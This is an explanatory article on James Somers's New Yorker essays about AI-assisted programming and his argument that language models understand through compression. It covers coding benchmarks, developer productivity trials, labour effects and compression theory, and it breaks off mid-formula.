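# James Somers's New Yorker essays on AI, programming and machine thinking

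## What did Somers say about programming in 2023?

James Somers is a writer and programmer in New York who has published two much-discussed essays on artificial intelligence in *The New Yorker*. "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft" (November 2023) is about a working programmer watching GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, write code. "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" (November 2025) argues that such models have a kind of understanding. This account of both essays draws on published responses that quote and summarize them, not on the essays themselves.

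Somers is a programmer as well as a writer. In 2021, in *Writing, Technically*, an episode of the trading firm Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, he said he spent about three quarters of his time at the firm writing code and the rest as a sort of writer in residence, helping colleagues with their documentation. He was still posting on the firm's blog in September 2026. His first article in print, according to his website, was a long *Atlantic* profile of Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A later *Atlantic* piece, "The Coming Software Apocalypse," annoyed some programmers. In *Software Reality*, Tim Bray (2017) called much of it deeply wrong. He had first tweeted that it was weird to read non-coders on coding, but took the tweet back after finding plenty of evidence that Somers was an accomplished developer.

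### What GPT-4 could do for a programmer

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Program code is also text, so a network trained on a lot of it can continue a half-written function much as it continues a sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model of this kind, further trained on human feedback about its answers.

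OpenAI's scores from March 2023 show that GPT-4 was uneven at code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions, it got 67.0% right, against 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems on the practice site Leetcode, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the fifth percentile.

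There was already some reason to think these limits would change. OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, relating the loss L (prediction error) of smaller models to the computing power C used to train them. The term c is the loss that no amount of computing power removes. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, but the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. So a lab could make a model better at predicting code by training it with more computing power, although the lab couldn't tell from a lower loss which programming jobs the model would manage.

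Poldrack, Lu and Beguš (2023), in *AI-assisted coding*, tested GPT-4 through ChatGPT on 32 data-science problems of the sort a researcher might bring to it. A person checked the code and asked for fixes, giving up on a problem after about five minutes without working code. GPT-4 solved 23 of the 32, 12 of them on the first prompt. A one-sentence request for code to download the 100 most recently committed Python files from GitHub, the site where programmers store and share their work, also succeeded at once.

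Models could rarely fix problems in large existing programs. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects and asked models to write the change that would resolve each one. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes averaged about 33. A model succeeded if the project's tests passed after its change. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. GPT-4, which the team could afford to run on only a quarter of them, resolved 1.3% even when given the right files. When the team cut those files down to the lines that needed editing and a little code around them, its score rose to 3.4%. The models had to write each change in one attempt. Coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps, became effective later.

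### The eulogy

Somers's essay appeared a month after SWE-bench. Huxiu's *AI编程的悲剧，并不只在于它杀死了软件* (2026), a Chinese commentary (the title means roughly "The tragedy of AI programming is not only that it killed software"), recounts the essay's best-known episode. A friend of Somers who knew only a little about coding used GPT-4 to build an iPhone app in a few hours. Somers had loved computers since boyhood, when he once spent days trying to get "Hello, world" to appear on a screen, and he had worked through years when companies competed for programmers and paid them well. Somers thought of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo and apologized for being so powerless.

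His own sessions with the model unsettled him as well. *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* (Clark, 2024) recounts that Somers got working code in seconds that would normally have taken him hours or days, and sometimes code he doubted he could have written at all. Coding had always felt endlessly deep to him, and now he found himself "wanting to write a eulogy for it." Programmers had been automating other people's work for decades, and sometimes their own. They told each other to think of every advance as a tide nipping at their feet, and to keep learning to stay dry. Somers wrote that this was sound advice "until there's a tsunami."

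The comparison with Lee fits the shock of GPT-4 better than its ability at the time. AlphaGo had beaten one of the best Go players alive, while GPT-4 would have lost to more than 95% of the ranked competitors on Codeforces. It was best at small, well-described jobs that programmers could do but found slow. Somers admits that he isn't especially good at the fiddly parts of programming, so the comparison was probably close enough in his own case.

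### Why he felt more secure

The essay grows more hopeful about programmers' prospects before it ends, which readers who remember only its eulogy for programming tend to miss. In the passage Longreads excerpted, Somers writes that "a layperson can't wield it the way a programmer can," and that he feels somewhat more secure in his profession than before.

Part of his reason is that GPT-4 took skill to use. He describes it as an instrument one has to learn to play. In one project, which involved search and highlighting, he asked for too much at once and the model failed. He started over several times, asking for less each time, until he had broken the problem into small, unambiguous pieces that added up to what he wanted, and knowing how to do that is a good part of a programmer's knowledge.

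Another part is noticing mistakes. Poldrack and colleagues asked for a hurdle model, which is a statistical model for counts with many zeros. ChatGPT estimated the model's two halves separately, whereas the standard method fits them together. The wrong version matched the test data nearly as well as a correct one, so a user who looked only at the output would have accepted it. This supports Somers, but catching the error required knowledge of statistics more than of Python. An expert in another field who can't code might therefore get further with GPT-4 than one would expect of a "layperson."

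Somers also has an economic reason for feeling secure. He expects that as software gets easier to make, there will be more of it, and programmers will design, configure and maintain it.

Somers ends the essay by suggesting that what we should teach the next generation may be a spirit and not a skill. He writes that the people who now become coders would once have tinkered with waterwheels and crop varieties, or in Newton's day with glass and clocks. He noticed in an oral history that many of the pioneers of neural networks had played with radios as children. Their successors, he suggests, might stay up late taking apart the AI systems that their parents thought of as black boxes, and he concludes that "hacking is forever."

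This ending is slightly at odds with what comes before it. If it takes a programmer to steer GPT-4 and spot its mistakes, programming is still worth teaching for that reason alone. Warren Sack makes this argument in *Learning to Program* (2026), without referring to Somers. He says people should learn to do what machines can do because otherwise they can't judge whether the machines do it well. Sack also cites a 1962 forecast by Peter Elias, then head of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, that within ten years there would be very little left to teach about programming. Elias was badly wrong, but nothing like GPT-4 existed when he made the forecast.

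### Skill, demand and pleasure

The essay mixes claims about the value of the skill, the demand for programmers and the pleasure of the work. Considering them separately is useful because any of them could come true without the others.

Somers expects that skill at writing code will matter less, and that it will matter more to know what is worth building, what users like and how to explain things to people. He borrows a friend's phrase for this, "the revenge of the so-so programmer," and includes himself, having failed many of the coding tests in big technology companies' interviews. If he is right, employers should pay less for fluency in code, and the gap between a novice and a veteran who use the same model should narrow.

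Demand for programmers' time equals the amount of software the world wants multiplied by the hours each piece takes. If models cut the hours per piece to a fifth, the amount of software has to grow more than fivefold before programmers have more work than they started with. Somers is betting on that sort of growth. He is also betting that people will keep the design and maintenance for themselves, which looks shakier, because nothing in next-token prediction limits a model to writing new functions rather than changing old ones. In 2023 the SWE-bench results supported him, since they showed that models couldn't fix things inside a large program.

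Wages and headcounts don't show whether the work stays enjoyable. Somers told Signals and Threads in 2021 that prose can be painful to write, whereas programming is delightful, "like playing a little video game." In the essay he says that he has always found the fiddly parts the most calming, and these are the parts a programmer could now hand to GPT-4. So someone might keep the job, earn more and like it less. Or the jobs could disappear while people carry on coding at night for fun. Somers's closing line about hacking would still be true in that case, so it offers little comfort to anyone who needs the salary.

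### The first readers

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to the essay on his blog on November 14, called it nuanced despite its headline and mostly agreed with it. He highlighted a passage in which Somers says that programming takes knowledge or skill less than it takes patience, or maybe obsession, to get through one tedious obstacle after another. Willison hoped that AI would remove much of this frustration from learning to code and so allow many more people to learn. That seems plausible, and the early experiments with GPT-4 are consistent with it. But if Somers is right about patience, then employers were partly paying for a tolerance for tedium, and the change Willison hoped for would be worse for experienced programmers than for learners.

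Longreads interpreted the essay as mainly about the pleasure of programming. In its reading, GPT-4 had permanently changed programmers' work but couldn't diminish the puzzle-solving spirit that draws people to coding.

Ben Werdmuller, in a post titled *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, recognized the feeling but doubted that coding was going away. Most programmers no longer write assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions, yet there is still plenty of code to write. His more original point was that AI seemed to him to replace libraries, the packages of ready-made functions that programmers share, more than the main body of a program, since programmers could now ask for a function that fit their exact needs. He worried about upkeep, because people maintain and improve libraries over the years, and it wasn't clear that any person or model would do the same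 for a function that ChatGPT wrote once. He also wondered whether models could keep improving if they wrote more and more of the world's code, and whether the way people code would stagnate. If he is right about upkeep, Somers's prediction of more maintenance work looks better, though the work would be fairly dreary.

Clark, whose design company Big Medium was already using AI to write front-end code and automated tests, thought the models were displacing programmers' attention more than their jobs, so that people would focus less on how to build a thing and more on what to build and why. He granted that the models were faster than his team and, in some ways, better at technical execution, but said they still missed the big picture and couldn't reliably grasp the human context. This is close to Somers's own view of which skills will last. But Clark's view depends on a weakness the models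 had in February 2024, and he noted how far AI had come in the previous six years.

When he linked to the essay, Jason Kottke (2023) quoted Somers's suspicion that skeptical non-programmers, having seen ChatGPT produce wooden prose and bogus facts, were underestimating what was going on. A software engineer disagreed in the comments, arguing that the hard part of the job is finding out what people need. The engineer wrote that anyone who can explain that precisely enough for an AI has done most of the work and might as well write the code. The engineer added that code generators encourage bloated code, which is a problem because developers spend far more time reading code than writing it.

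The first of these complaints looks wrong for small jobs, since Poldrack and colleagues often needed only a sentence or two. They also had GPT-4 rewrite Python files from GitHub without changing what the code did, and the median number of warnings from an automatic style checker fell from 0.23 per line to 0.09. But a style checker can't measure how clearly code explains the ideas behind it, which was what the engineer cared about. The engineer had the stronger case in 2023 for programs of several hundred thousand lines, where most professional work happens.

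## How has his forecast for programmers held up?

The engineer's point about large programs has weakened since 2023, largely because programmers no longer use models the way Somers did. He asked GPT-4 for a piece of code, tried it and asked again. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Desikan, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, nine in ten developers surveyed by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, were using coding agents at least once a week.

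### From snippets to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop. The programmer describes a job, and the model outputs a command, such as one to search or edit the project's files. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. If a test fails, that result includes the error message, so the model can try to fix the problem with its next command. The loop continues until the tests pass, the model stops issuing commands or the programmer steps in. The models tested on SWE-bench in 2023 could not revise their code after a failed test.

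Sapunov (2026), in *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, dates the move away from hand-written code at Intento, his translation-software company. He finished his first complete projects with models around the turn of 2024–25. Throughout 2025, though, the models did badly on Intento's main platform, whose first version he had written by hand ten years earlier. They failed to account for dependencies between its parts and got even small bug fixes wrong. Colleagues who worked in that code every day could get decent results by supplying all the context. Sapunov first blamed the code's age but later concluded that the models lacked knowledge that existed only in people's heads. In May 2026 people still wrote probably the larger part of Intento's code by hand, but by November, according to the title, nobody did.

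This example comes from one enthusiast's company, but it fits Somers's prediction that skill at writing code would matter less. In 2025, knowing the platform helped Sapunov's colleagues. Someone equally fluent in the programming language but new to the company would have struggled with the same models.

### Projects with nobody steering

Somers thought a layperson couldn't use GPT-4 the way a programmer could. A demanding test of this is to give an agent a client's instructions and have it work without anyone guiding it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three judges compare the agent's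 work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

The best agent in October 2025 managed 2.5%. Evaluators found nearly half of the agents' work poor in quality and more than a third incomplete. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, and Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026) gave 16.1% as the best rate that July. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described a successor that was better at coding, reasoning and vision, so these rates may already be out of date.

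The increase probably reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. For the mid-2026 runs, the center ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the agents that developers use every day, and let them work on a project for up to 24 hours. It also added another agent to criticize the work as a demanding client would, which improved the results.

The index is only indirect evidence about programming. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the server-side code behind a website or app, because their judges couldn't easily evaluate it. They also left out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) classes the index with tests of non-coding work and argues that its tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could automate whole professions. In *How good are Fable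 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

A client who knows nothing about a trade can now get acceptable work from an agent on roughly one brief in six, which is more than Somers's remark about laypeople would suggest. But the client will have trouble telling which work is acceptable. Asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture, while the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. Somers said that programmers were valuable partly because they noticed mistakes, and he still looks right about that.

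### Are programmers faster?

There is more direct evidence for professional programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real fixes and features they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Nearly all of the 246 tasks were then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

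The team wanted to estimate

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A negative S would mean that AI saved time. S came out at +19%, so the developers were slower with AI. They had forecast a saving of 24%, and after finishing they still believed they had saved 20%.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Experts working on mature programs seem to have had the least to gain from the AI of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, the kind of work Somers describes. But the developers misjudged how the AI affected their speed, which is a reason to be careful with any programmer's account of hours saved, including Somers's.

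METR (2026) tried again with newer tools, reporting in February on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the original trial, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. These data can't settle how much time AI saves, but the fact that some developers turned down paid work rather than give it up suggests that they find it useful.

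METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth the effort before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants spent up to eight hours making a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot is evidence that newer models help more than older ones, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either helps.

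### More software, but whose jobs?

Somers bet that cheaper software would lead to more software, and so to enough work for programmers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that developers using AI write much more code, but that their releases of new software haven't grown as much.

Checking the code may be part of the reason. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records of 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. As of May 2026, individual developers had kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. If checking is part of the reason, the hours needed to finish a piece of software have fallen by less than the hours needed to type it. That would support Somers's argument that people will still have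 maintenance to do, at least until agents take over the checking as well.

Layoff figures are a poor guide to how many programmers have lost work to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The count covers all occupations and depends on the reasons companies give. Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, puts tech layoffs at 700,000 over the last few years, but says plenty of companies use AI as a pretext for cuts their owners wanted anyway.

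Layoff counts also miss junior programmers who were never hired. Payroll records by age and occupation would show that decline. But even a sharp fall in the number of young programmers employed wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because companies also stop hiring beginners when money is tight or when they have overhired. A better test would be to compare employers that adopted coding agents with similar employers that didn't.

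Desikan argues that senior engineers in rich countries benefit most, while junior developers, maintainers and offshore engineers in cities like Bangalore do the work that is easiest to hand to an agent. He draws on more than four million posts and comments from Hacker News and Reddit, engineers' essays, and conversations with former colleagues. One junior engineer at a large San Francisco company called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code." As Desikan acknowledges, people who post on forums aren't a random sample of programmers, so his evidence can't show how many jobs have been lost.

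If he is right, "the revenge of the so-so programmer" has left many such programmers worse off. Somers expected fluency in code to lose value, and the junior engineer told a reporter that he grieved because anyone could now have a skill he had spent years building. But senior engineers already have the skills that gained value, such as judging a design or knowing what to build. An employer can therefore want fewer novices even when an agent narrows the gap between a novice and a veteran on a single task.

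Even programmers who have benefited from AI are tired. Willison, who in 2023 hoped AI would take the frustration out of learning to code, can now run four agents at once, each on a different problem, and he is worn out by about eleven in the morning.

### Missing the work

Somers's wish to write a eulogy for coding seemed early in 2023, but by 2026 other programmers were writing their own. In *We mourn our craft*, Lawson complains that AI has turned the programmer into a kind of airport security agent, checking that nothing dangerous gets through. "The worst fact about these tools is that they work," he writes. He expects to miss the long nights spent on a difficult bug and the pride of having made something himself, but he sees no point in resisting, because programmers with mortgages will use whatever helps them keep their jobs.

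Some of Lawson's readers thought he had given up too soon. Several said they still wrote better code than the models. A 23-year-old who writes compilers for fun said that no robot would replace the relationship he had with his projects, which is close to Somers's "hacking is forever." Another reader had contributed two small changes to Pinafore, a program Lawson maintained, and remembered how carefully Lawson had reviewed them. That reader feared losing the company of other programmers more than losing the typing. Lawson conceded that something human was disappearing, and said this was why he had written the post.

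In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes losing his programming skill. He has coded for more than a decade and works at a big technology company, where he pastes problems, and even colleagues' questions, into an agent. When he took a coding test, partly for fun, he understood the solution well enough to teach it but couldn't write the code. He had forgotten how to build a tree, a basic way of organizing data, in Java. He calls this a "de-skilling epidemic" and asks whether AI will improve fast enough to make up for it.

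Other programmers like the new work better. Sapunov and his son made a browser game of about 15,000 lines in roughly two evenings. Claude wrote every line, while Sapunov played, said what was wrong and played again. Dash says that AI takes the soulful part out of writing or painting and leaves the drudgery, but that in coding it takes over the drudgery and leaves the soulful part. He also expects people who loved elegant code for its own sake to grieve, and the larger group who took up programming as a stable job to have a harder time.

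Programmers disagree, however, about which parts of the work are drudgery. Somers found the fiddly parts calming, while Dash would count many of them as chores. Agents have helped a great deal if a programmer mainly wanted the finished game, but those who liked the fiddling have lost something, even if the game is just as good.

### Does anyone need to read the code?

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, makes a more practical case for continuing to read and understand code. He argues that code is a by-product of coming to understand a problem clearly, and that people can't delegate this understanding to AI. When a program fails, somebody has to work out what went wrong and answer for the damage. That has to be a person, because an AI can't suffer a fine or a prison sentence, and people can't take responsibility for what they don't understand. He accepts that people can leave the code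 unread in a prototype or a tool for their own use, but not in software for hospitals, banks or aircraft.

Desikan recounts a case that supports Somers. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey taught a student team whose product became fragile. After about two months of work, even small edits caused failures, and nobody on the team could explain the product's design decisions. Engineers now call this gap in a team's understanding of its own system "cognitive debt."

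The reply is that people can judge a program by what it does. If the tests are thorough, nobody has to read the code, just as few programmers read the machine code their compilers produce. Lawson used to think a senior developer would always have to review an agent's work. He now has other agents look for bugs and clean up the code, and says he is shocked by how well this works.

But a compiler translates exact instructions, while an agent has to guess at whatever the programmer left vague. A test catches a wrong guess only if somebody thought to test for it. Checking the output wouldn't have caught ChatGPT's faulty hurdle model, for instance. AI reviewers have also been too lenient. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges passed 6.25%. This gap probably overstates the problem for programmers, because code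 is easier to check than a bathroom design.

Testing works best when people can say exactly what a program should do, and working that out takes much of the clarity that Ewerlöf cares about. Sapunov writes readable specifications, has tests in place before the code and records design decisions. A programmer who does all this may understand a system well without having typed any of it. The students ran into trouble because nobody understood the design, and reading every line would have been only one way to prevent that.

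### Somers in 2026

Somers has since written about wanting to use computers less. In *The paper computer* (April 2026), he imagines answering the day's email with a few pen strokes, or marking up a printed draft on the couch and having software send his notes as if he had typed them. He likes to outline with note cards on a table because he can cut, stack or draw on them without anyone having programmed those options. He stays on screens for convenience, since a paper calendar can't update itself, but he hopes AI could provide that convenience without a visible screen.

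A roboticist had told Somers about excavators that could scan loose boulders and fit them into a wall, a kind of building that people have mostly given up because it takes too much labor. Somers was moved by the thought that "our future could feel less futuristic than pastoral," though he wasn't sure that it would happen or that people would want it. He had already tried a small piece of that future by writing the first draft of the post by hand in a notebook and uploading it to ChatGPT, which transcribed it almost perfectly.

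## What is his argument that language models think?

Somers's second essay moves from what language models can do for programmers to whether they understand anything. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, and the blogger Med Kharbach, in *Does AI Think and Understand?*, both summarize the argument. Put together, their accounts give four steps:

1. Thinking includes understanding, which means having a grasp of what is going on. Understanding is mostly separate from an inner monologue.
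2. To understand something is to use a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. Somers takes this idea partly from Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?*
3. Training on next-token prediction gives a language model a compressed model of this kind.
4. So language models understand, even if they have no inner life.

Somers words the conclusion more cautiously. He attributes no inner life to ChatGPT, but writes that it "seems to know what it's talking about."

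Kharbach retells an example from the essay. On a hot day, Somers's friend Max was at a playground where the children's sprinkler wasn't working. He found a maze of old pipes and valves, photographed it and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The model identified a backflow preventer of the kind used in irrigation and pointed out a yellow valve that probably controlled the water. Max turned the valve, and the sprinkler came on.

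The story supports step 3, the claim that training produces a model of the world that is good for prediction. GPT-4o in effect predicted what would happen if Max turned the yellow valve, and the prediction was about water rather than text. But this is one success, and people are less likely to tell stories about failures. There may have been only a few valves to choose from, and the training data may have included advice about very similar equipment. A better test would use many unfamiliar arrangements of pipes, including some where the obvious valve is the wrong one. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish steps 1 and 2, which are claims about what thinking and understanding are.

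### Understanding without an inner monologue

Somers thinks people have confused themselves about AI by picturing thought as "something conscious, like a Joycean inner monologue." People often grasp a situation without narrating it. A plumber may see which valve is shut before putting it into words, and a driver can brake for a cyclist in the middle of a conversation. These examples make it plausible that understanding doesn't need a monologue, but they don't show that it needs no experience, since the plumber and the driver are both awake and looking.

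Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, tries to close this gap with the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that understanding mostly depends on neither, and that when it does depend on consciousness, it needs only aspects of access consciousness that current models can replicate. The plumber's hands, speech and plans all have to draw on the fact that the valve is shut, but it is harder to say what the feeling of seeing it adds. If Masley is right, Somers can deny that ChatGPT has an inner life without weakening his argument that it thinks.

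Arguments against AI consciousness can therefore miss Somers's point. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* recounts one that Chiang, a science fiction writer, made in *The Atlantic*. A language model will write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan if asked, but nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. Chiang says the helpful chatbot is just as fictional a character. Somers could agree with all of this and still ask what lets the model write plausible lines for Caesar.

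### Baum's compact program

Baum, who trained as a physicist and became a computer scientist, published *What Is Thought?* in 2004. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes its central claim that meaning is "equivalent to capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world."

The claim rests on a formal version of Occam's razor. If a short program fits enough examples, it will probably fit new ones too, because there are so few short programs that one is unlikely to fit by luck. There are about a million programs 20 bits long. If each gave the right answer only half the time, each would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of fitting 40 independent examples. The chance that at least one of the million would fit them all is about one in a million. In the abstract of a talk on his book *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) conjectures that meaning arises in a similar way. A compact program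 that works in the world has to reuse its parts, and those parts come to capture real concepts.

Baum located this program in our DNA, however, rather than in the brain. Palermo puts the human genome at no more than 750 megabytes, and Baum estimated that its effective content might be only about 10 megabytes. Somers applies the idea to learned networks instead, writing that AI models "compress experience just like real neural networks do." This differs greatly from Baum's view that evolution had produced most of the program before a child learned anything. Palermo admired the book, yet concluded in December 2020 that human-level language would need much more grounding in a world that the AI interacts with. So someone can accept Baum's thesis without accepting Somers's view of language models.

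In *What Is Thought?*, a review of Baum's book, Laakso objected that WinZip compresses files, but nobody thinks it has captured their meaning. Baum would presumably have answered that WinZip doesn't compress enough kinds of data into a small enough space. But Laakso saw no reason to think that a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more kinds of data into less space would understand them.

### Why prediction is compression

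Compression is linked to prediction because the number of bits needed to record an outcome depends on the probability a model assigns to it. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each bit can halve the remaining possibilities. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

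If a poor model gives each correct word in a ten-word passage a probability of 1/1024, encoding the passage takes 10 × 10 = 100 bits. If a better model gives each correct word a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes 10 × 1 = 10 bits. Someone could recover the passage exactly from either encoding, but the better model's encoding is a tenth as long.

A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this number of bits in practice. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that comes next, divides that slice in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final slice is the product of all the probabilities, and any binary number that picks out that slice identifies the text. A receiver with the same model can work out the same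 slices and recover the tokens one by one. Good predictions leave a wide final slice, which a short number can pick out.

The loss that labs minimize in training is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's predictions. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that training a model to predict text therefore trains it to compress text.

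But the receiver needs the model as well as the number. The minimum description length principle counts both:

total length = L(model) + L(data given the model).

Suppose the better model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the poor one but saves nine bits per word. The combined length of model and data is then greater with the better model for a ten-word passage, but smaller once the passage reaches 112 words. A model could also predict the passage perfectly by storing a copy of it, but then the model's description would grow by about as much as the data shrank. The principle thus favors a model that has found reusable regularities over one that has memorized. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a model does worse on new data if training compresses the old data below their entropy, the average number of bits that their real unpredictability requires.

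### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress one-gigabyte collections of Wikipedia text, small grayscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compressed all three more than the standard programs did. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original.

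| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting the model itself | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but it beats the standard compressors on either set of figures. Its training data included Wikipedia, so memory may have helped with the text, but probably not with the images and speech, because Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text. It adapted to each 2,048-byte piece as it went along. A small network trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images, so the ability seems to come from a model's large size and broad training. This is still a long way from understanding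 a picture, because a compressor can save a lot of space just by exploiting the fact that neighboring pixels tend to be alike.

The last row looks so bad because the model takes up 140 gigabytes and the data only one. If Chinchilla kept the same rate on more text, it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes before its total, including the model, was smaller than LZMA2's. Another way of counting removes most of the penalty for size by having the sender transmit the short training program and the receiver train the model from scratch as the data arrive. Whether a huge network counts as "compressed" therefore depends partly on the method of counting, and in Newport's and Kharbach's accounts of his argument, Somers doesn't specify one.

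*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Huang and colleagues in which models that compressed text better also scored higher on tests of other abilities, and the relationship was nearly linear. Somers would expect this. But larger models with more training tend to improve at everything, so the correlation can't show that compression produces the other abilities.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a result directly relevant to Laakso's SuperWinZip. It concerns compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its code. Arithmetic coding can turn a good next-token predictor into an order-preserving compressor that is at most two bits worse on average. A good order-preserving compressor can also be turned into an equally good predictor. Because the codes are in order,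 texts that begin the same way sit next to one another, and a quick search can find how much of the range of codes each possible next token takes up.

Without the ordering, the equivalence can fail badly. For example, each file might contain 10,000 random-looking bits, followed by the 200-bit key that a known program used to generate them. A compressor can store just the key and regenerate the rest. A next-token predictor has to predict the random-looking bits before it sees the key, and it can't guess them, so its encoding is about fifty times as long. This assumes there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers think they exist.

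A SuperWinZip could therefore compress perfectly and be useless for prediction. This is a serious problem for the slogan that understanding is compression, but less of one for Somers, who on Newport's account requires the compressed model to make predictions. He still needs to explain why good prediction amounts to understanding, which no theorem about code lengths can show.

### Chiang's blurry JPEG

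Chiang had already used compression to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The New Yorker* in February 2023, he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a lossy format, which saves space by discarding details of an image. Willison (2023), who called the analogy brilliant, summarizes it as saying that ChatGPT is a lossy compression of a vast amount of information and fills the gaps with grammatically correct guesses. getAbstract's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* also covers his contrast between Google, which offers quotations, and ChatGPT, which offers paraphrases. If Chiang is right, invented facts result from the loss of detail in compression, and fluent paraphrase hides how much is missing.

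Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) replies that a chatbot doesn't have to recover the original text. There are many ways to write a good encyclopedia article on a topic, and the existing one is a more or less random example. What we want is a short program p that describes the whole set of good articles. If the set has m members and x is the actual article, then at best

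|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x),

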